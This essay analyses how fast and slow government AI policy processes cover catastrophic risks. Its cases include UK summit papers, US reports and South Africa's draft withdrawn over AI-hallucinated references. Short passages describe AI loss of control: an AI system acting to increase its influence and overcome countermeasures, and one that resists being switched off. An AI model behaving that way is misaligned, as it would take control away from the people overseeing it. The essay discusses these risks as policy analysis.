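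Meanwhile the sectors keep adopting AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that infrastructure operators increasingly rely on AI for their core work and are taking on risks, some of which are still poorly understood. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still struggle with. They also argue that precautions will become much more expensive once AI is built into these systems, so if an assessment arrives in 2027, some of the cheaper remedies may no longer be available.

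## Covering catastrophic risks

The published documents offer little evidence that short deadlines lead officials to leave out catastrophic risks. Officials mostly covered the catastrophes they were asked to cover. The agencies that assessed US infrastructure in 90 days almost never estimated how likely an ordinary AI failure was, and the likelihood of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate because most of the catastrophes people fear from AI have not happened yet. Researchers who had nearly two years could not say how likely an AI catastrophe is either.

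### Why these risks are easy to drop

Officials can use geologists' estimates of how often supervolcanoes erupt, even though none has erupted in recorded history. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research institute RAND, explain that geologists date deposits in rock and layers of sulfur in polar ice. The latest estimates put the eruptions about 15,000 years apart, or a chance of about 0.007 percent a year. An older study allowed for gaps as long as 714,000 years, but the estimated gaps shrank as researchers corrected for eroded and undiscovered deposits.

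No such record exists for AI, so Willis and colleagues had to rely on opinion surveys. In 2016 and 2022, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 produced 2 percent. These figures are not much use to a ministry because the question has no end date, so the answer can't be converted into a yearly probability, and because it doesn't separate an engineered disease from an AI system that escapes control.

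Expertise is also hard to get quickly. Many people who understand weapons work under secrecy rules, and many who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that sell them. In 2024 DHS found that AI companies had "inconsistent access" to expertise on chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. DHS proposed to teach the people who test AI models about these threats, provided they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. A clearance can take months, a large part of a 180-day schedule.

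The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) points out that many experts who expect human-level AI soon have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally cannot examine the inner workings of the leading models. An official with only a few weeks to complete an assessment may struggle to find someone who is well informed, free to talk and has no commercial interest in AI.

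The third difficulty is that some catastrophic AI risks do not clearly belong to any one ministry. A health ministry will usually make sure that a national risk assessment covers epidemics, and an energy ministry will do the same for blackouts. Loss of control of AI could concern the ministries of technology, defense and the interior, but it is not the main responsibility of any of them. DHS similarly complained, according to FedScoop, that work on AI was spread across agencies and that the United States had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development. Weapons are an exception, because DHS has an office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

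### Unhurried assessments leave them out too

Haste is probably not the main reason for these omissions, because general national risk assessments seem to have similar gaps, even though governments usually revise them on a regular cycle with an established method. These assessments compare dangers such as floods, epidemics and terrorism. In 2023, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson examined five of them and found few global catastrophic risks, if any. They cite Kohler's analysis of nine assessments, which had the same result.

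Boyd and Wilson partly blame the risk matrix, a colored grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose the highest severity column is for "more than 1,000 deaths". A flood that kills 2,000 people once a century causes an average of 20 deaths a year. An engineered epidemic that kills 2 million people once in a thousand years causes an average of 2,000 deaths a year, a hundred times as many. Both go in the same severity column, but the epidemic goes in a lower likelihood row, so a minister looking at the grid would conclude that the flood is more urgent.

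Boyd and Wilson found that the largest risks matter much more than their absence from the assessments suggests, even after discounting future harm heavily and counting only people alive at the time of the disaster. These assumptions allow for an objection many people would raise, that speculative deaths in the distant future shouldn't outweigh this year's floods.

British civil servants described a similar gap. Citing twelve interviews with them, Hilton told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are hard to estimate the likelihood of, or improbable but very severe. Twelve interviews is a small number, and Hilton gave this evidence after COVID-19, when it was easy to see what planners had missed. But the finding fits the pattern in other countries.

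### Coding four hazards

A simple coding scheme for comparing AI documents covers four hazards: biological or chemical weapons made with AI's help, cyberattacks on infrastructure, loss of control, and cascading failure, in which the breakdown of one AI system brings down others that depend on it. The first three are close to the list in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study that asked 24 American experts how law and policy could prevent AI catastrophes. The fourth matters because many organizations may come to depend on the same few AI suppliers.

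For each hazard, a document gets one of four codes:

- Absent, if the hazard does not appear.
- Named, if the authors mention the hazard without explaining it, as in "AI could help terrorists make weapons".
- Described, if they explain how the harm could come about, for instance by a terrorist using a chatbot to plan experiments and a remote laboratory to carry them out.
- Rated, if they give both a likelihood and a severity, in numbers or as a ranking.

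Like GAO's checklist for the sector assessments, the code records whether something is present, not how good it is. "Named" and "described" are hard to distinguish, and another reader could reasonably change several of the codes below by one step.

| Document | Time taken | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Loss of control | Cascading failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
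| UK papers for the AI Safety Summit | April to October 2023 | Described: AI may help "design biological or chemical weapons" | Rated: digital risks "most likely", with "the highest impact" | Described: could be "permanent and catastrophic" | Described: key systems "fail in unexpected ways" |
| US weapons report | About 180 days, then eight weeks before release | Described: AI may change the "means, accessibility, or likelihood" of an attack | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
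| US AI Action Plan | 181 days | Named: "harmful pathogens" | Named: "cyberattacks" | Absent | Named: "if systems fail" |
| RAND assessment | Nearly two years | Described: "Malicious actors could use AI" | Named: "new cybersecurity risks" | Described: "human disempowerment" | Described: failures "hard to avoid, detect, and correct" |

The British papers cover catastrophic risks most fully and were among the fastest to be produced. The only rating in the table also comes from them.

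### The British papers of 2023

The UK government published three papers in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety. The main paper, *Frontier AI*, covers the most capable general-purpose models. Annex A looks ahead to 2030. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is a short security assessment.

The authors were clearly in a hurry. In Annex A, government scientists thank more than 50 experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines" and admit that they had not done justice to some important considerations.

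Even so, the main paper covers weapons in some depth. It explains that AI models could already help to plan laboratory experiments and correct mistakes in them, and could send instructions to "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers control remotely. It also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that studies had not yet compared people using AI with people using an ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much the AI added. A minister can act on this because it identifies the experiment that would reduce the uncertainty.

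The UK government describes two routes to loss of control. People may hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until they can no longer take them back. Or an AI system may act to increase its own influence, which would require a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended. The government thought the AI systems of 2023 had early signs of the relevant abilities, such as manipulating people, but not enough of them to pose a significant risk.

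Annex A adds pathways to catastrophe and five scenarios for 2030. In one pathway, a single company gains such a lead that its model controls several key systems or underlies the models that do, and those systems then fail. This is the clearest account of cascading failure in any of the documents. In one scenario, freely available AI agents make cyberattacks on infrastructure much more frequent, and intelligence services discover terrorists using the same agents to try to develop biological weapons. The scientists didn't say how likely any scenario was. They reported only that many experts considered an existential threat from AI very unlikely, and that there was not enough evidence to rule one out.

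Annex B rates digital risks, including cyberattacks, as the most likely to occur by 2025 and as having the greatest impact. It also defines terms such as "unlikely", which means a probability of 25 to 35 percent, and describes AI fully automating hacking by 2025 as unlikely. The definition is useful because one reader may otherwise take "unlikely" to mean one in three and another one in a hundred. The code is generous, however, because the digital group also includes fraud and scams, and Annex B does not rate attacks on infrastructure separately.

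Annex B could give ratings partly because it looked no further than 2025. The other two papers look further ahead and cover loss of control, but they have no ratings, so the British government described the catastrophic risks without rating them. A longer schedule might have allowed it to rate them, but asking the experts for a rough range for each scenario would have taken little time.

The summit's scope explains much of the coverage. In the *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organizers announced a focus on misuse, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and "critical system interference", and on loss of control. These risks make up most of the coding scheme. Because the organizers had already chosen them, officials did not have to decide under pressure whether the papers should cover them.

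They also had more freedom than people writing a strategy. The main paper carries a notice that it "does not represent a policy position", and Annex A has a similar one. A frightening scenario is easier to publish quickly when no minister has to defend it or pay for a response.

### The weapons report and the AI Action Plan

In an October 2023 order, President Biden asked DHS for a report on how AI could affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, but the public did not see it until 21 June, according to MeriTalk. The office consulted the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators of AI models.

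The report covers one hazard, so it would be unfair to mark it down for omitting the other three. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) summarizes the report's reasoning. Public AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver a weapon. An attacker would still need a laboratory, but could perhaps use a cloud lab, possibly anonymously. Weak enforcement of existing biological and chemical security rules would add to the danger. The recommendations follow from this account and include keeping some sensitive data out of the material companies use to train AI and overseeing remote laboratories more closely.

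This is better than most of the sector assessments managed, since ten of the 17 didn't match remedies to risks. The passages that Nextgov quotes are vague about likelihood. AI "could increase the likelihood" of dangerous research outcomes, but the passages don't give a starting level or the size of the increase, so a reader can't tell whether the chance of an attack might rise by a tenth or tenfold.

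The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was written in about the same amount of time but covers catastrophic risks much less. It names weapons and cyberattacks as national security risks that the most powerful models may pose, and directs the government to test for them. It funds research on controlling AI systems but does not mention the danger that people might lose control of them. President Trump had ordered the White House to draft a plan for American dominance in AI.

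Unlike the much slower RAND study, the plan calls for preparations to limit the effect on critical services when AI systems fail. Willis and colleagues list no measures for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe because they considered the possible outcomes too uncertain to plan for. That seems too strict, since hospitals can practice working without their computers whether the cause of the failure is an attack, a faulty update or something nobody has thought of.

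### The slow documents

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring DHS and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. They asked RAND to carry it out, and Willis and colleagues published the assessment in 2024. It covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

The researchers used the extra time for work that hurried officials tend to skip. They searched several research databases with set keywords, assessed all six hazards using the same questions, and had outside experts review the draft. They looked at deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption to society and the loss of human capabilities, because a disaster that kills few people can still bring down a government. They also listed a pause in AI development among the ways to reduce the risk, an option that a plan for dominance would not include.

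Their main conclusion about AI is that it makes other dangers worse. Malicious people could use it to cause a catastrophe, or the systems could fail in ways that are hard to notice and correct. They rate neither the likelihood nor the severity of the risk, and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain". They also write that the uncertainties make it difficult to determine how the risk will change over the next decade, but their table lists it as increasing.

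Unlike most of the agencies in 2024, they explain why they give no probability. For new or poorly understood risks, they would have little confidence in an estimate from any source, including a structured survey of experts. They also argue that ranking such different hazards by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". The first reason is convincing for AI. The second is weaker, because a government that divides money between asteroid detection and AI safety is comparing the two even without probabilities. Still, they meet the standard set for catastrophic risks at the start, which allows a probability to be left out only if the reason is given.

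The bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives also had time. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024), its 24 members worked for ten months and produced more than 150 findings and recommendations in over a dozen policy areas. The task force's 273-page report has chapters on topics ranging from data privacy to farming and small business, but none devoted to catastrophic risk or loss of control.

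The task force recommended evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it at least named the first hazard. It also wanted Congress to exercise "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Autonomous weapons are a serious subject, but a different one from AI that escapes its operators' control. The task force was looking for proposals across all of AI policy that both parties could support, and a longer schedule would probably have given it more of them.

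### Deadline or instructions

Among these documents, the instructions predict coverage of catastrophic risks much better than the time taken does. The summit's organizers asked for misuse and loss of control, and the British papers cover both. Biden asked about weapons, and the resulting report covers them. The 2022 law required coverage of global catastrophes. The AI Action Plan and the House report cover catastrophic risks least. Both came from people who had been given a different task, and one took almost twice as long as the other.

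Five documents are too few to settle whether short deadlines affect how well governments cover catastrophic risks, especially since three of them were written because someone was already worried about catastrophe. They show that a government can cover these risks quickly if it wants to, but not how often governments do so when hurried. Adding Canada's strategy would not help much, because the government hurried the consultation and then delayed the text.

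As with CISA's template, haste could also have affected the instructions. An official drafting an order on a short deadline may copy the list of risks from the last one, and none of the documents would show that. A risk may also be more likely to be covered when a specific office is responsible for it. Weapons, which have their own office at DHS, appear in all five documents, while loss of control, which no office is obviously responsible for, is the hazard that the AI Action Plan leaves out.

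A comparison of the British papers with the RAND study shows that extra time allowed a systematic search, outside review and a wider view of harm. It did not produce likelihoods for AI risks, because the researchers were reviewing published evidence and there was very little of it. Another year of reading would not have helped, but a year of experiments might have, for instance a trial that compared people using AI with people using a web search. Such a trial can easily take longer than a 90-day or 180-day deadline allows, so a government that wants the result in its next assessment has to commission it before anyone sets the deadline.

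### Too much room or too little

Some experts think that catastrophic risks already get too much attention. The UK government acknowledged the complaint that they distract from harms AI is causing now, such as wrong medical diagnoses and biased decisions. In Annex A, its scientists warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be "inefficient". They reasoned that many future risks will be larger versions of present ones, so work on current fraud and cyberattacks also prepares for later ones. Critics add that nobody can test claims about systems that don't exist yet, and that AI companies benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful.

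Others, including Boyd and Wilson, think these risks get too little attention in national risk assessments, which help decide what governments pay for. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar argument about AI strategies and wants resilience and risk management to be core elements of them. He presents this as a way to compete, which may persuade governments that think safety slows them down.

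The two sides are partly talking about different documents. Someone who had read only the British summit papers could reasonably think loss of control was getting plenty of space. The AI Action Plan, the document with money and agencies behind it, does not support that impression. For national strategies and risk assessments, there is better evidence that loss of control does not get plenty of space.

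Addressing present risks only partly prepares a government for future ones. Better defenses against hackers today will also help against future attacks, and a hospital that can work without its computers is safer in both cases. But tackling fraud or biased hiring software does little to prepare a government for an AI system that resists being switched off, so someone has to assess that risk separately.

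The worry about speculation is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but it doesn't justify leaving catastrophic risks out of an assessment. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophes and that expert guesses may be the best available, but points out that analysts can do more than ask experts for a probability.

One option is to start from the minister's decision and work out how likely a disaster must be to justify a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is greater than one in 10,000 a year. If the safeguard would stop only half of such disasters, the threshold is one in 5,000. If experts disagree about whether the probability is above the threshold, the assessor can tell the minister that the decision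 depends on that disagreement.

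## Checking the sources and the draft

The last step before publication is to check the draft. In April 2026 South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy 16 days after publishing it, because some sources in its reference list did not exist. Officials had worked on the policy for well over a year, so a long schedule doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the sources.

### What the checks involve and what they cost

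The checking times below are rough estimates for a draft like South Africa's, with 86 pages and 67 references. They assume ten minutes to check each published source, two for each document already in the department's files, and fifteen for each of 100 figures.

| Check | What it involves | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the references | Finding each source where the reference places it | One working day for one person |
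| Tracing the figures | Following each number to its original source and redoing any sums | Three working days for one person |
| Outside review | Experts who did not write the draft read it, and the authors respond | Two to four weeks |
| Record of changes | Saving each version, with who changed what and which tools they used | A few minutes a day |

Only the outside review is hard to fit into 90 days. South Africa's plan for its redraft set aside all of October for an expert panel's final review, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. The record of changes takes little work, but it has to start on the first day, because it is hard to work out months later who pasted in a paragraph. Officials may not have to keep one. In the United States, National Archives guidance exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules, as Will (2026) reported in *Agencies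 can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If tidying a reference list counts as personal convenience, an American official could do it with a chatbot without keeping a record.

Checking comes at the end of the schedule, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. Suppose a team has 100 days and keeps the final ten for checking. If the consultation and the drafting each overrun by five days, no time is left to check anything. Skipping the checks also has no visible effect at first. Ministers would notice a missing chapter, but an invented reference looks the same as a real one until someone tries to find it.

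### How South Africa's draft fell apart

The communications department published the draft on 10 April 2026 and invited comments until 10 June. On 24 April the organization Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

The next day News24 published *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). The reporters had looked up the references and contacted the journals. One reference was to an "AI Policy Journal", but they could find no evidence that it existed. Another was to an article in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose managing editor said the journal had never published it or anything else by an author named Burman.

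The department at first told News24 that these were "minor referencing discrepancies" and did not affect the policy's substance. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that Malatsi disagreed, withdrawing the draft on 26 April and saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue". The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), on 12 June, two days after the comment period would have ended.

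### How many references were false

At least six of the 67 references were false. News24, which reported that figure, said it could not establish the exact number. In June ITWeb wrote of "as many as six", which makes six the maximum instead of the minimum. Nobody seems to have published a full count.

*The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, puts the share at "at least 10%" of academic sources. Six of all 67 entries in the draft's list is 9 percent. But the list, which the Government Gazette printed in full, includes 28 submissions from companies, public bodies and others. Six of the remaining 39 entries is 15 percent.

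A careful reader could have spotted the problem in minutes. Seven entries are journal articles about AI in South Africa or Africa as a whole, and none has a link, though nearly all the other journal articles do. Five of the seven are the false references that News24 printed. The other two may be genuine, but a checker should have started with all seven.

The list also has ordinary mistakes. One entry combines two sources into one, and another describes an international standard on big data as a standard on AI.

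### The cause and the people responsible

Malatsi said in his April statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* prints in full, that the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. On 26 May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told a parliamentary committee that two officials had acknowledged the use of ChatGPT in editing the draft, which nobody had disclosed at the time. Moonstone reported that she also said the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but did not confirm this when the committee's chair pressed her.

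The references are unlikely to have come from the Chilean document. Four of the five that News24 printed have "South Africa" in the title, and a Chilean author would have little reason to cite or invent them. A chatbot translating or adapting the document for South African use could have added them, but the department has not shown that this happened.

The department suspended the two officials and stressed that this was not a finding of guilt. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026) reports four suspensions, but that figure also covers the Department of Home Affairs. In May, Jordan-Dyani expected the investigation to finish within 60 days. It was still under way in mid-June, according to ITWeb, and there is no public sign of an outcome.

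Members of the committee doubted that two people could fully explain the failure, since the draft had passed through several stages of review and approval. Malatsi conceded that there was "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reported that in September he described his feedback to the department as "very, very robust" from the first draft on. That same week, the headline of an article by Whitehead (2026) quoted him on what the reviewers had missed: *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Both statements can be true, because the reviewers were probably reading the policy's proposals and it seems to have been nobody's job to open the references.

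### Where the redraft stands

Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts, led by Benjamin Rosman of Wits University, to review the new draft. Their job is to challenge the policy's positions and check its evidence and references, while the department does the writing. On 2 June, a week after the department presented the panel to Parliament, the national science academy (ASSAf, 2026) called for more transparency and expert oversight.

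The department first aimed to publish the new draft in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that by late October the drafting team had a deadline of 30 November, and that the draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. On 24 November, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that officials had told the committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. The public will therefore probably wait about eleven months or more for a replacement because of mistakes that one person could have found in a day.

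### Whether haste was to blame

The process as a whole was slow. The department published the framework behind the policy on 25 October 2024 (Engineering News, *Deadline looms for comments on framework*), 532 days before the draft. By April 2025, experts were already complaining about slow progress (TechCabal, *Ahead of April review, South Africa’s AI policy faces pressure to deliver*, 2025).

The last stage could still have been rushed. The framework, the *South Africa National AI Plan* (2024), had only twelve references. All twelve reappear in the 2026 draft, but the five false references that News24 printed are not among them, so those five were added after the framework.

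There is a little evidence of pressure near the end. The draft listed finalizing the policy as a task for the 2025/26 financial year, which ended on 31 March, but the department did not publish the text for comment until ten days later. According to ITWeb, officials were planning in February to take it through government committees in early March and to Cabinet later that month.

However, there is no evidence that anyone shortened a check to save time. The draft had entered the Cabinet approval process by February, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), so officials had at least five weeks before publication to look up the references. Checking had also been weak in 2024, when the framework cited the wrong edition of a standard AI textbook and misspelled an author's name, and both mistakes remained in the 2026 draft.

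Undisclosed AI use and the lack of a reference check explain the draft's failure better than haste does. Dear South Africa, a campaign group, disagrees. In *The Hallucinated Policy*, it calls the drafting "rushed" and treats the withdrawal within 16 days as proof. A quick withdrawal shows that the mistakes were easy to find, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone wrote the draft.

### An American report with a 100-day deadline

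The US "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 had the same fault, and its deadline was short. In February 2025 President Trump gave a commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., 100 days to assess the causes of chronic disease in children. A week after publication, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the report's sources did not exist. The report credited one of them to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some of the report's links contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds.

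| | South Africa's draft AI policy | US health report |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 532 days from the framework | 98 days from the order |
| References | 67 | 522 |
| Known to be false | At least 6 (9%) | At least 7 (1%) |
| Time until journalists reported it | 15 days | 7 days |
| Government's response | Withdrew the draft | Corrected the report and kept it |

The document that took longer to produce had a higher share of references known to be false, but both counts are minimums, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

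The American deadline may well have contributed, because the report's reference list was so long. At ten minutes each, one person would need eleven working days to open all 522 references. A hurried team might instead check ten at random, which would have had a 13 percent chance of including at least one of the seven. The same check in South Africa would have had a 64 percent chance of including a false reference. If all six false references were among the 27 published sources that were new since the framework, checking ten of those at random would have had a 96 percent chance.

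Even on a 100-day schedule, five people could have opened all 522 references in a little over two days. In both countries, someone apparently used AI and nobody checked the result. Two cases are too few to show how much a short deadline adds to the risk of this happening.

The American report also misused real studies. It cited one review when discussing whether psychotherapy works as well as medication, but one of the review's authors said it had not covered psychotherapy. Confirming that a source exists would not catch this kind of mistake.

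The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and replaced the file. That was quick, but readers can't tell from a new source whether the original claim was based on any evidence. Malatsi's response was more candid but much slower. He could perhaps have checked the whole draft in a few weeks, republished it with a list of the changes, and restarted the comment period.

### Checking a draft in three days

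Two people who did not write the draft could check a document the size of South Africa's in three days.

1. On the first morning, stop all editing and ask everyone who worked on the draft to state in writing which AI tools they used, and on which passages. Canada's industry ministry disclosed this kind of use for its consultation summary. Software that claims to detect AI writing makes too many mistakes to replace the question.
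2. Spend the rest of the first day opening the references, starting with those that are new since the last version. Look in the journal issue that the reference gives. A librarian named Waite did this when a colleague could not find two articles, and saw completely different ones in their place, according to Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026). Waite then searched for the whole list and found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. A search tool can help to locate a source, but a person should open it.
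3. On the second day, read the cited passages and trace the figures, beginning with those that support a recommendation. In passages where someone used AI, check every factual claim, including those without a reference. Compare the draft's numbers with each other too. South Africa's draft mentions 32 submissions on the framework, but only 28 entries in its reference list carry that label.
4. On the third day, remove any claim whose source has failed, unless the authors can produce the evidence they used when they wrote it. One of the checkers then signs a dated record of what they opened and what changed. If anyone edits the text after that, the checkers look at the new passages before publication.

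## Comparing fast and slow processes, and telling haste from other causes

South Africa's draft AI policy took more than five times as long to produce as the American report on children's health, and both contained invented references. Governments have produced AI documents at many speeds, but comparing the quality of the fast and slow ones can easily mislead, because governments that hurry tend to differ from others in more than speed.

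### Why a plain comparison misleads

A government that wants a growth plan often wants it soon because it believes it is in a race. The wish for growth can then explain both the short deadline and the lack of risk analysis. This is called confounding, which means that a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. In the invented example below, all of the risk assessments and none of the growth plans cover catastrophic risks, however long they took to write.

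| Schedule | Growth plans | Risk assessments | Documents that cover catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
| Slow | 1 | 5 | 5 of 6 |

The slow documents look five times as good, even though time has no effect on their quality. Budget rules similarly distorted the comparison of American rulemaking.

Money is another confounder. If officials work every day, a rich country that assigns 30 of them to a 90-day assessment gets 2,700 person-days of work, while a poorer country that assigns three for a full year gets 1,095. The shorter assessment then receives more than twice as much work.

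With enough documents, researchers could adjust for such differences. But separating just three factors (fast or slow, growth or risk, rich or poor) requires eight kinds of documents, and the earlier comparison of how governments cover catastrophic risks had only four documents in its table.

Comparing two pieces of work by the same institution rules out some other causes of a difference in quality, since wealth, the legal system and many of the staff stay the same. Comparing one piece of work with its original plan is even better. Neither method holds everything constant, because an institution's aims can change between one document and the next.

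### Sweden's early report

Sweden comes closest to a fair test of fast against slow processes. On 7 December 2023 its government appointed an AI Commission, a temporary expert committee, and gave it until 1 July 2025 to propose how the country should develop and use AI. The commission reported on 26 November 2024, after 355 of its 572 days. The government had written the terms of reference for the longer schedule, so they show what it wanted from an unhurried process.

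Sweden's AI Commission chose to finish early. In the foreword to its roadmap, it argues that AI is changing too fast to wait for "total and complete knowledge" (AI Commission, 2024). It also thought weak political leadership was one of Sweden's main problems and hoped an early report would prompt decisions.

| What the government asked for | What the commission did |
|---|---|
| Research, higher education and AI infrastructure | Covered, with chapters on research, skills and computing power |
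| Sweden's role in EU and international rules | Covered in a chapter on international positions |
| More use of AI in public administration | Covered, with a proposed "AI workshop" that public bodies would share |
| Venture capital and innovation | Covered in a chapter of its own |
| Security and democracy | Covered, with a proposed institute for AI security |
| Draft laws, where needed | Left several proposals for later inquiries to turn into law |
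| Costs and other impacts | Gave costs in November 2024 and an overview of impacts in February 2025 |

The commission kept every subject but saved time on the detailed work that normally follows a proposal. Swedish rules require committees to analyze the impact of what they propose, so the commission had to publish a second report in February (AI-kommissionen, 2025). The analysis takes about 15 pages to cover 75 proposals, which would cost 16.7 billion kronor over ten years. The commission did not calculate how the proposals would change companies' administrative costs, saying that an overview had no room for this.

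The July deadline did not force the commission to be so brief, since it still had at least four months left. But all three of its secretaries had left by 30 November, leaving only the chief secretary and one assistant. The commission also says that many of the proposals were too unfinished to analyse precisely. This is plausible, but they were unfinished partly because the commission stopped early.

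The second report also contains small errors that suggest weak checking, though committees with plenty of time make such mistakes too. It gives the cost of the AI workshop as 2,145 billion kronor, but the yearly figures add up to 2,145 million. It also says that the five largest proposals make up about two thirds of the total cost, when they come to 60 percent.

Haste does not seem to have narrowed the consultation much. The commission held over 200 meetings with more than 150 organizations and other parties, or about 1,000 people according to AI-kommissionen's launch slides. The formal consultation began later, on 4 March 2025, when the finance ministry asked public bodies, companies and associations to comment on the February report, to which the commission had attached the roadmap (Finansdepartementet, *Remittering av betänkandet AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige*, 2025). The request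 went out 98 days after the roadmap appeared, which used up nearly half of the 217 days the commission had saved.

A reader who sees only the finished roadmap could also blame haste for a gap it did not cause. In its consultation response, the city of Gothenburg called the absence of proposals on schools a shortcoming, though it knew that the government had told the commission not to make any (Göteborgs Stad (2025)). Similarly, the government asked for research priorities based on existing analyses of AI's risks, not for a new risk assessment, so Sweden's experience can't show whether haste would have weakened one.

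The evidence on industry's role is thin. In *AI Commission proposals welcomed* (2024), the technology industry association TechSverige was pleased that several proposals from its own reports appeared in the roadmap. It had published those reports earlier in 2024, so the commission could draw on them during its work. But ideas such as treating computing power as critical infrastructure were common by then, and the association would have been no less prepared with a later deadline.

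The commission reported early and wanted the government to fund its proposals in the spring budget of 2025, but the government's action plan for its AI strategy appeared at least nine months after the roadmap. The plan, *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, cites decisions from the parliamentary session that opened in September 2025.

### Two EU proposals on the same law

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, prepared its AI Act over almost three years. It appointed a group of 52 experts in June 2018, published a white paper of policy options in February 2020 and proposed the law in April 2021. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act to simplify the rules and delay some of them.

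| | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| First formal step | June 2018 (expert group) | 9 April 2025 (first consultation) |
| Main consultation | 19 February to 14 June 2020 (116 days) | 16 September to 14 October 2025 (28 days) |
| Replies to it | 1,215 | 513 |
| From its close to the proposal | 311 days | 36 days |
| Analysis | Full impact assessment | Staff working document |

An impact assessment compares several ways of solving a problem and estimates the effects of each on the economy, society and the environment. For the AI Act, the Commission compared four main options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI systems. Its internal review board rejected the first draft in the winter of 2020–21, and officials had to revise it substantially. A 36-day interval is too short for that kind of review and revision.

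The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) has no impact assessment. The stated reason is that the amendments are "technical in nature" and leave no options worth comparing, not that the Commission lacked time.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, collects trade associations' views on when the rules for high-risk AI systems should start to apply. One wanted fixed dates, another wanted the start to depend on when technical standards were ready, and two telecommunications groups wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The Commission could have compared these options. Its own guidance requires an impact assessment when it has a choice between policies. The proposal was also not a sudden response to a crisis, because the Commission had announced the omnibus in its 2025 work program.

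The staff working document did contain some analysis, mostly of what companies would save. Niestadt reports estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, about half from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The proposal deals with people's rights much more briefly, stating that it should not change the law's effect on them. EU data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed dropping that duty. They also opposed ending the registration of systems that makers themselves judge not to be high-risk. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, goes further and argues that the Commission should never have proposed the package.

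The Commission faced a real deadline. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards companies needed in order to comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the rules would have applied. A year-long impact assessment would have missed the August deadline. But the Commission could have proposed the delay separately and assessed the permanent changes later.

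The slow process also had failures. The 2021 proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. The Commission also now thinks complying with the law could cost companies more than it estimated in its full impact assessment.

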